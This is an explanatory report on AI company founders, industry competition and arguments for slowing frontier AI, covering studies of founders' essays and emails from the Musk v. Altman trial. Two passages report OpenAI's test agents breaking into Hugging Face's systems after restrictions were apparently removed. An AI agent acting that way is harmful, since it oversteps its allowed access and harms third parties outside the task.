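# Founder culture, competition between AI companies, and the case for slowing down

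## The companies, their founders and the argument against their pace

Only a few companies train frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general AI capability to date. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Founders still run most of these companies. Several of these founders used to work together, and most have said publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm. Critics argue that the founders' belief in themselves, together with commercial rivalry, has produced a race in which safety suffers, and that someone should slow it down.

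| Company | Founded | Founders | Leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Hassabis |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Altman, with Brockman as president |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and others | Dario Amodei |
| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | 2023 | Elon Musk and others | Musk |
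| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | Mark Zuckerberg and others | Zuckerberg |

### How one laboratory became several rivals

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI was founded the next year in response. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), its founders thought a nonprofit was the most trustworthy body to build and guard AGI, in contrast to Google's for-profit laboratory. Altman was then running Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* recounts that Brockman had just left the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer.

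OpenAI then split twice. Musk left its board in 2018 after a quarrel with the other founders over control. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the commercial boom. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. He has since folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. In October 2026 he announced the name SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

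### Founder culture

Founder culture is the set of norms and stories in the technology industry that give founders unusual authority and encourage vision, speed and risk-taking. Its best-known story is probably that of Steve Jobs, who lost a fight with Apple's board in 1985, came back in 1997 when the company was close to bankruptcy, and turned it into one of the most valuable in the world. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded from this that a company suffers when professional managers push out its founder.

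"Move fast and break things" was an internal motto at Facebook until 2014. Zuckerberg explained it to prospective shareholders in 2012 by saying that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. This was fairly sensible advice for a social network, where an engineer who broke a page could usually fix it within hours.

Investors also had reasons to favor founders. A venture capital fund makes most of its profit from one or two companies out of dozens, and it can lose no more on a failure than it invested. It therefore benefits from backing people who will gamble on something very large. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2010 that founders tend to make better chief executives than hired managers because they know the business thoroughly, have authority with the staff and think long-term. Some founders also kept legal control of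 their companies. When Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, their founders held a separate class of stock with ten votes per share.

Critics worry about applying these habits to a technology whose failures may be impossible to repair. It is less clear how fully AI companies have adopted these habits. OpenAI deliberately departed from the Silicon Valley pattern by starting as a nonprofit, and the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for founding them.

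### The argument in five claims

Put together, the critics' case runs as follows.

1. The founders of AI companies believe that they are specially fit to build this technology.
2. That belief multiplies rival companies.
3. Rivalry makes each company go faster.
4. Speed reduces safety.
5. So people outside the companies need to restrain them.

Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former governor of India's central bank, suggested in a column for Mint that perhaps none of the laboratories' "messianic leaders" trusts the others with the power that very capable AI would bring, and that each feels only he would handle it well. He offered this as one of several possible motives.

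The founders' own accounts are milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Someone who holds this theory need not think himself uniquely fit, only better than whoever would lead instead, and that is reason enough to start a company. Brockman once made a still milder claim. He said of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", only to make sure that it goes well, a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes against OpenAI's later conduct.

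Distrust between the founders is easier to document than self-regard. When Altman told a podcast that he worried about a few powerful players controlling AI, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that listeners took it as a reference to Amodei. The chronology fits the idea that such distrust leads people to start companies. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AGI to Google, and people who had left OpenAI started two of the companies in the table. The idea fits Google and Meta less well, since both were already rich and had large businesses to protect when they took up frontier AI. The prospect of so much money might well have attracted other entrants even without distrust.

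### Rivalry, speed and safety

In a development race, each developer gains from being ahead of its rivals, so each has a reason to go faster than it would alone. A company that brings a release forward because it expects a rival to publish next week is racing. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all released models in a single week of July 2026, according to Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026). That timing is consistent with a race, but it doesn't show whether any of the companies hurried.

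Competitive pressure makes a company reluctant to slow down because it expects to lose customers, investors, staff or influence. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in October 2026, it warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. This is better evidence than most of what companies say about themselves, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

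Some of the pressure comes from a belief about what the winner would get from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It is "full" when no human takes part, and Anthropic's research already shows a partial form. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The reviewers credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

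Rajan doubts the common belief that the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model would pull permanently ahead. He thinks the leader might gain a month or two, but followers would copy or leapfrog it, especially since the companies can hire each other's staff. He may well be right, but this does little to weaken the claim that rivalry produces speed, because people who believe a permanent lead is possible will race for it even if it isn't.

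SpaceX rents computing capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google, and Musk reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. A company that falls behind in building models can still speed up the race by renting computing capacity to the leaders.

The argument that speed creates danger depends on an externality, a cost of one party's action that falls on others and that the party therefore does not count in full. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which then bore part of the cost of OpenAI's experiment. A developer that tests a model for another month loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead, while the lower chance of an accident mostly benefits people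 outside the company. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore test too little, and even less when a rival is close.

Insiders have said this happens. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios reported. This is one person's account of one company.

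Amodei disputes how general the effect is. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but says that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is his own account of his company's success. He also concedes that the method works best for whoever is leading, and that being in the lead accelerates the field.

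In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, how much safety is lost by losing a year depends on which year it is. He now thinks that an extra year or two would be worth a great deal.

### Kinds of restraint

People who want AI development to go more slowly may want a pause, pacing or a ban. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on security. Pacing means slowing capability development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has adopted one small measure of this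 kind, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. A ban makes it illegal to build a stated class of system, either permanently or until set conditions are met. An example would be a law against training any system more capable than people in every field until scientists could show how to control it.

In practice, pausing and pacing overlap. Amodei rejects pausing AI development, but he has postponed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to pace development as a whole.

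Restraint can also be unilateral, where a company slows down alone, or coordinated, where a rule binds all competitors. The critics look outside the companies for restraint because a company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. OpenAI made this complaint itself in an essay by Altman and Brockman on 30 November 2026, saying that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and asking for shared standards.

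Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, objects that a rule binding American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In September he said "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Rajan thinks the risk is manageable because he expects no country to gain a permanent advantage. He also suspects that China might slow down too if it saw the United States do so, though neither man can point to a test of this.

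### Accepting some of the claims and not others

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, says he believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he thinks this makes little difference, because Amodei's concern comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions and new technologies tend to develop where there is money to be made. On this view, replacing every founder with someone modest would lead to much the same race. Karpf still concludes that the companies need outside restraint, and he wants government to enforce it.

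Google is a partial test of his view. Sundar Pichai, a hired manager, became chief executive in 2015, and the company still joined the commercial race after ChatGPT. The test is only partial because Hassabis, a founder, leads the AI work and Google's own founders kept their special shares.

The remedy depends on what drives the race. If it is the founders' character, a board with the power to dismiss them might slow it. If it is revenue and fear of rivals, a new chief executive would face the same pressures, and only a rule that applied to every company would help.

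A reader can also accept that AI development is moving faster than safety work without thinking anyone is insincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, wrote in September that he believed the company was trying its best. In the same post, which Axios quoted, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Someone could also accept that founders are vain and the race is real, and still agree with Amodei that competition can raise safety standards, or with Bessent that restraint would only help China.

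### Early December 2026

The people running the AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that employees had called for one in July. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's September essay, while Trump refused the proposal and China's *Global Times* treated it as an attempt to hold China back. On 30 November, four years after the release of ChatGPT, Amodei announced his training delay and asked for legislation. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Altman and Brockman called hours later for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

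Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It said that Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Google introduced three Gemini 4 models the same month (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026).

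Tech Trenches concluded that Anthropic had postponed a training run that outsiders could not see, while releasing all its products on schedule. That is a fair point about verification but weaker as a charge of hypocrisy, because pacing was never a promise to stop releasing models, and the limits Amodei wants depend on coordination across the industry, as Umoh noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. But the leaders did not sound as if they expected a slower year. On 1 December, the day after he asked for limits, Altman told an Amazon conference in Las Vegas that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

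## How founders describe themselves: studies of their public writing

The critics' case starts from a claim about what founders believe, and outsiders know those beliefs mainly from what founders publish. Several researchers have read this writing closely, in some cases coding it sentence by sentence. Most of them were looking for related traits, such as faith in technology or a preference for certain words, rather than self-regard itself. So they have learned more about how founders describe AI than about whether founders think they are uniquely fit to build it.

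### Scoring faith in technology

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded 14 texts that seven technology executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is his own name for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complicated social problems. He assembled it from four ideas of earlier writers:

- *Tech goggles* means seeing a social issue mainly as a technical one, for instance by reducing fairness to a number.
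- *Solutionism* means looking for a single fix to a problem with many causes, as when someone expects AI tutors to end inequality in education.
- *Techno-chauvinism* is the conviction that technology beats every other kind of remedy, whatever the circumstances.
- *Cult of technology* is an almost religious confidence in what present or future machines can do.

He thinks these habits reinforce one another. Someone who sees schooling as a technical problem will look for a technical fix, defend it by arguing that technology is superior, and trust technology more after any apparent success. This cycle is a theory, and his scores are not a test of it.

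To get the scores, he attached codes to individual sentences. His example "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" gets one code for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising utopia. Other codes record how an author handles a worry about AI, for example by dismissing it or by proposing a law. He counted each code per 1,000 words, multiplied the count by a weight of one or two, and added up the results into a total for the doctrine (F) and a total against it (A). Then he calculated:

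adherence = F − A

balance = the smaller of F and A, divided by (F + A)

Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has ten sentences that promise utopia, each with a weight of two, and eight that acknowledge a risk, each with a weight of one. Per 1,000 words, that is five of the first kind and four of the second, so F is 5 × 2 = 10 and A is 4 × 1 = 4. Adherence is then 10 − 4 = 6, and balance is 4/(10 + 4), or 0.29.

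| Text | Date | Adherence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | September 2024 | 55.15 | 0.09 |
| Vinod Khosla (investor), *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* | 2024 | 32.38 | 0.26 |
| Pichai, post on the Paris AI summit | 2025 | 28.83 | 0.18 |
| Altman, article in *The Washington Post* | July 2024 | 9.51 | 0.30 |
| Khosla, *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons* | 2017 | −0.94 | 0.49 |
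| Pichai, article in the *Financial Times* | 2020 | −6.35 | 0.43 |
| Amodei, speech at the UK AI Safety Summit | 2023 | about −23 | low |

The average adherence score over all 14 texts was 13.37, which is moderately favorable to the doctrine, but the standard deviation was 22.49, so these people do not share one outlook. In ten of the texts, the author both promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as what drives progress. Authors also acknowledged risks quite often, though many then offered a technical remedy or played the risk down.

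Amodei's very low score is probably partly due to the occasion. He was speaking at a government summit on AI safety, explaining Anthropic's safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A speech on that subject is unlikely to contain many promises of utopia.

The totals behind each pair of scores can be calculated from the scores themselves. Altman's two 2024 texts contain about the same weighted amount of criticism per 1,000 words, roughly 7 points in July and 6 in September, but his enthusiasm rose from about 17 points to about 61. Between 2020 and 2025, Pichai's critical total fell from about 26 to 8, while his favorable total rose from about 20 to 37. However, Altman wrote the July piece for a newspaper that policymakers read and the September one for his own website, and Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience more than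 a change of mind.

He also reports that the executives' writing became polarized after the release of ChatGPT. Adherence rose for five of the seven authors, and the most extreme scores in both directions date from late 2023 or later. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because ten of the 14 texts come from after the release and only Khosla and Pichai have texts from both before and after it. The sample includes no earlier texts by Altman, Amodei or Andreessen, who account for most of the extreme scores, so it can't be used to tell whether their writing changed.

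Some of the coding choices are also debatable. Proposing a technical remedy for a danger counts toward the doctrine with the higher weight, so an executive who calls for more research on controlling AI gains as many points as one who dismisses the danger. Rebutting a criticism also earns points, even if the criticism was mistaken. Pérez-Urbina admits that the weights are subjective and describes his study as "anti-TSD discourse from a concerned techno-optimist". A coder with different sympathies might have ranked the texts differently.

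Only three of his seven authors (Altman, Amodei and Suleyman) helped found a frontier AI laboratory. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing long enough to include. Musk tends to make his case in interviews and short posts. *Prophets of the algorithm*, a study in a Spanish journal, uses his appearance on Joe Rogan's show to examine how online communities turn a speaker into a charismatic figure.

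### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared only two essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and found the same four moves in both despite their differences. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and written in flat declarations, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and qualifies nearly everything. The two men's companies also compete and have different reputations on safety.

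One pattern is to disclaim the role of prophet and then prophesy. Near the start of one essay, Amodei says he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts cures for most cancers, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett argues that the disclaimer isn't ordinary caution, because real caution would have narrowed the predictions, and he thinks they are as sweeping as they would have been without it. Amodei complained again of "language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, so his distaste, at least, seems settled. The evidence for Altman is thin. Barkett relies on a passage in which Altman concedes that "it will not be an entirely positive story", but there Altman is admitting risk, not disclaiming anything about his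 own role.

Both men also present AGI as the next step in a history already under way, though neither quite claims that nobody could stop it. Altman runs through the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett observes that a path leads to a place that already exists, and that Altman compresses decades of disputed research and enormous investment into three words, "deep learning worked". But Altman's path depends on compute, energy and will, which people can withhold. When Amodei writes that "this is where humanity was already headed", he means democracy and the rule of law, which he thinks AI could help us reach sooner. He calls the movement toward them a statistical tendency.

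Concessions to risk follow a similar pattern in the two essays. On the loss of jobs, Altman writes "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and he compares today's workers to lamplighters, whose trade disappeared and whom nobody now envies. Amodei goes into much more detail, listing five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes guesses look calculated, such as 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. This seems a little harsh, since by naming the limits Amodei shows readers where they can challenge his forecast.

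Barkett's point most relevant to founders' opinion of themselves is that Altman and Amodei suggest their companies are indispensable. Neither discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice in his essay. Barkett argues that they make the suggestion through the word "we", which shifts between meaning humanity and meaning the company. Altman wants to put AI "into the hands of as many people as possible" without specifying whose AI. Amodei ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", which Barkett reads as grand despite the modest phrasing. He may be right, but it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against his reading. If Amodei had mentioned Anthropic on every page, he would have been promoting it, and because he hardly mentions it, Barkett takes its importance as implied.

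The sample is only two essays, published within weeks of each other. Amodei may have been responding to Altman, or both may have been following a fashion. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressure could explain part of the similarity, and he has no company in a different position to compare them with.

Pérez-Urbina read the same two essays but distinguished between them. He gave Altman's the highest adherence score in his sample and classed Amodei's as "benign techno-optimism", his term for hope about AI combined with serious attention to risk and to remedies outside technology. The two researchers disagree largely because of their methods. Pérez-Urbina counted how often each kind of sentence occurred, so Amodei's many qualifications lowered his score. Barkett could discount those qualifications because he considered where the essay as a whole leads its reader.

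Barkett does not accuse either man of bad faith. He concludes that being in this position leads a company to describe itself this way, at least partly regardless of who runs it. His conclusion fits Dave Karpf's view that new leaders would change little, and it weakens any argument that treats the essays as evidence of the founders' characters.

### The vocabulary of safety

Founders' essays are a small part of what their companies publish. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, for "ethics" and related words. Only 16 articles (3.8%) contained any of these words, and 11 of those had a single use. In 2024, OpenAI's articles contained forms of "safe" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The article with the most uses of "ethics" announced a new chief compliance officer,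 and the word was part of his old job title at Uber.

The words were more common in OpenAI's research publications, where 31 of 180 contained them. Two of the three publications that used them most had outside co-authors.

The yearly counts are raw totals, so the count for "safety" may have risen partly because OpenAI published more. Words also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions, and only later referred mainly to laws and company rules. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by looking at the phrases around the word. A company can also discuss bias or privacy at length without writing "ethics".

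They accuse OpenAI of ethics-washing, meaning the use of moral language for the sake of reputation. The charge is odd because the company rarely used the word "ethics". They are more convincing when they argue that talk of safety gives authority to technical staff. The engineers who built a system are well placed to judge whether it will behave as intended, but they have no special standing on who should lose work to it or who should decide. A founder who defines the main problem as safety has therefore made himself look like the right person to solve it, whether or not he meant to.

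### Where critics think the beliefs come from

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly helped lead Google's AI ethics work, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements aim to improve the human body and mind, and others to do the most good or protect the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share a hope of remaking humanity through technology, and that this hope has roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

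In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres explained how people who regard the redesign of humanity as an engineering problem could hand the job to a superintelligence. It might then bring immortality and abundance, or people might lose control of it and die. This would explain why the same founders warn of extinction and hurry to build it.

The origins of an idea don't show what a particular founder believes, though. Pérez-Urbina notes that longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, has led some people to pursue AGI and others to oppose it. What founders read doesn't show what they believe either. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, point out that Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman have all said they like Iain M. Banks, whose novels describe a society of plenty under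 benevolent machines. Amodei also draws on one of the novels at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*. But Banks wrote from the left, and readers with such different politics may have taken very different things from him.

The journalist Karen Hao focuses more on what the beliefs do for a company. Her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), compares AI companies to colonial empires that took resources and labor and justified it with a civilizing mission. As Wilfley and colleagues summarize her, she argues that unenforceable ethical promises made secrecy and concentration of power seem normal. For example, she describes how Sutskever reinterpreted OpenAI's commitment to openness as openness in spirit. She also highlights a comparison Altman once made between companies and religions. On Hao's account, the mission helps leaders excuse broken promises whether or not they believe in it.

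Cal Newport, a computer scientist, puts much more weight on sincere belief. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill billions of people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. He argued, however, that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning this race will care less about the damage they do. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks OpenAI removed restrictions from its agents because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test it saw as a milestone.

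Newport says that OpenAI's interest in selling shares may have played a part, but that conversations with people connected to the companies convinced him that futurist ideas matter more. He doesn't identify these people, so readers can't check what they told him.

Newport may also be too confident about what the companies can't build. A commenter on his post objected that AI models scored no better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Even if the commenter exaggerates, such fast progress makes it hard to be sure what is out of reach. But Newport could be wrong about this and still be right about motives, since people race just as hard for a prize that exists.

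Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz's partner, describes himself in almost the opposite way to worried founders such as Amodei, who presents AI as dangerous and careful builders as necessary. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Andreessen presents the careful people as the danger. He declares that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". One enemy he names is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back an innovation whose dangers they do not yet understand. Pérez-Urbina found more outright dismissal of concerns in the manifesto than in any other text he coded.

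Andreessen flatters builders as a class, but his argument doesn't depend on any founder being specially trustworthy, because he wants as many people as possible to build. An industry of people who share his outlook might well race too, so the critics' first claim, that founders think themselves specially fit, describes only one way a race could start.

### Warnings as a sales pitch

Some critics doubt that the founders' warnings are sincere. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that 17 days after Amodei's essay of January 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It argues that warning that AI is the most consequential technology in history also shows investors how much money is at stake, that claiming to be the responsible company sets Anthropic apart from its rivals, and that talking about China makes the investment feel patriotic.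 It also argues that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, are too modest for someone who really expects civilization to be at risk within a year or two.

Newport has made a similar charge. According to the Observational Epidemiology blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he once suggested that Anthropic had earned a Nobel Prize in marketing. He also thinks its staff are true believers, which is consistent with the charge because a warning can be sincere and still help sell shares.

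The timing proves little, because companies usually need more than 17 days to arrange a round of that size. Anthropic was probably negotiating with investors before the essay appeared. But Amodei would have known that the investors were going to read it.

Warnings that founders gave when they had less to sell are better evidence of sincerity. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while he worked at Google. It is therefore unlikely that either man invented his concern to impress investors in OpenAI or Anthropic, though Altman was soon recruiting staff and donors for a laboratory meant to make AI safe.

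Policymakers are also an audience. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shifting power and shaping policy, and they cite a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She repeated a one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed that May. Executives who persuade a government that the main danger is a future superintelligence may gain influence over the rules, because few people outside their companies can claim expertise in it. They may also be right about the danger, and readers can't tell from the text of a warning whether they are.

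Defenders of the founders reply that some warnings came with sacrifices. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's statement that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, it is evidence against personal greed. It is weaker evidence against the charge of salesmanship, because a founder who plans to give his fortune away can still want it to be large. An action that sets the company itself back, such as delaying the training of a model, is more persuasive if outsiders can confirm it. Coxon's resignation is harder to dismiss as marketing, but he was an employee, and he was warning about companies like the one he left.

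The New Republic does not go as far as calling the founders hypocrites. It argues that even leaders who wanted to stop would lose staff to competitors and face lawsuits from investors. If so, a founder's essay can be both an honest warning and a pitch, and close reading will not separate the two. Messages that founders never expected investors or regulators to see are better evidence of motive, and the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made many of them public.

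## What the OpenAI trial showed about founders' motives

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and Musk v. Altman went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Lawyers for the two sides put years of emails, text messages and entries from Brockman's private diary on the public record. The founders had written most of the emails to one another.

### A verdict on timing

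Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was only a nonprofit. He argued that the money came with conditions, and that Altman and Brockman broke them by moving the work into a for-profit company and getting rich from it. He accused them of breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of helping them. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, both men removed, and OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company reversed. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions to his gifts, had helped plan a for-profit arm, and was suing to help xAI.

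After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk could not legally sue over harm that occurred before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk promised to appeal, but the judge said in court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

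The jurors had to consider what Musk knew and when. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes of PBS that Musk claimed to have followed OpenAI's changes only loosely and to have read just the first page of some documents. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough to sue earlier. That weakens his claim that he was a deceived donor, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders kept their promises.

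Each side's lawyers chose documents that helped their case, long passages are blacked out, and OpenAI had been publishing its own selection of emails since March 2024. The witnesses also had a lot to lose. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The founders' writing from the time is therefore better evidence than their recollections in court nearly a decade later.

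### An answer to DeepMind, 2015 to 2016

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this as one of several signs that the founders feared Google and DeepMind. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked.

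A month later he proposed five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and when it wasn't obvious what that meant, the five would decide. Musk replied "Agree on all". This comes close to the belief critics attribute to founders, since all five had made their names in technology companies and neither he nor Musk suggested consulting anyone else. But it was a quick email about a laboratory that did not yet exist, and OpenAI never had that board.

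In the same message, Altman advised waiting until the laboratory was under way to release a letter about regulation, so he was considering regulation but put starting the laboratory first.

Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding so it wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. At the trial, he testified that "in strict monetary terms" he had contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

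OpenAI was under competitive pressure from its first day, even though it had no customers or investors. On the morning of the launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone he had recruited, and he asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took. He wrote that it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy" if DeepMind won. DeepMind's Hassabis was not a party to the lawsuit, and Musk's message shows only how a rival saw him.

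In January 2016 Sutskever told his fellow founders that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruiting. Musk answered "Yup". That reply is hard to reconcile with his later claim, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), that he gave the money on condition that OpenAI be open source. The reinterpretation of openness that Karen Hao criticizes was therefore in place within a month of the launch.

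### Who would control the company, 2017

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers found that training a program to play the video game Dota 2 took far more computing power than they had expected. Sutskever estimated in July that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than donors were giving. Musk had begun to doubt that a nonprofit was the right form. After reading about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, he wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. When the program beat top human players in August, he called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

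By then the founders agreed on a for-profit company but were arguing about who would run it. Brockman and Sutskever passed on their worries through Shivon Zilis. They wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power shared after the first two or three years. Musk replied to her, "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

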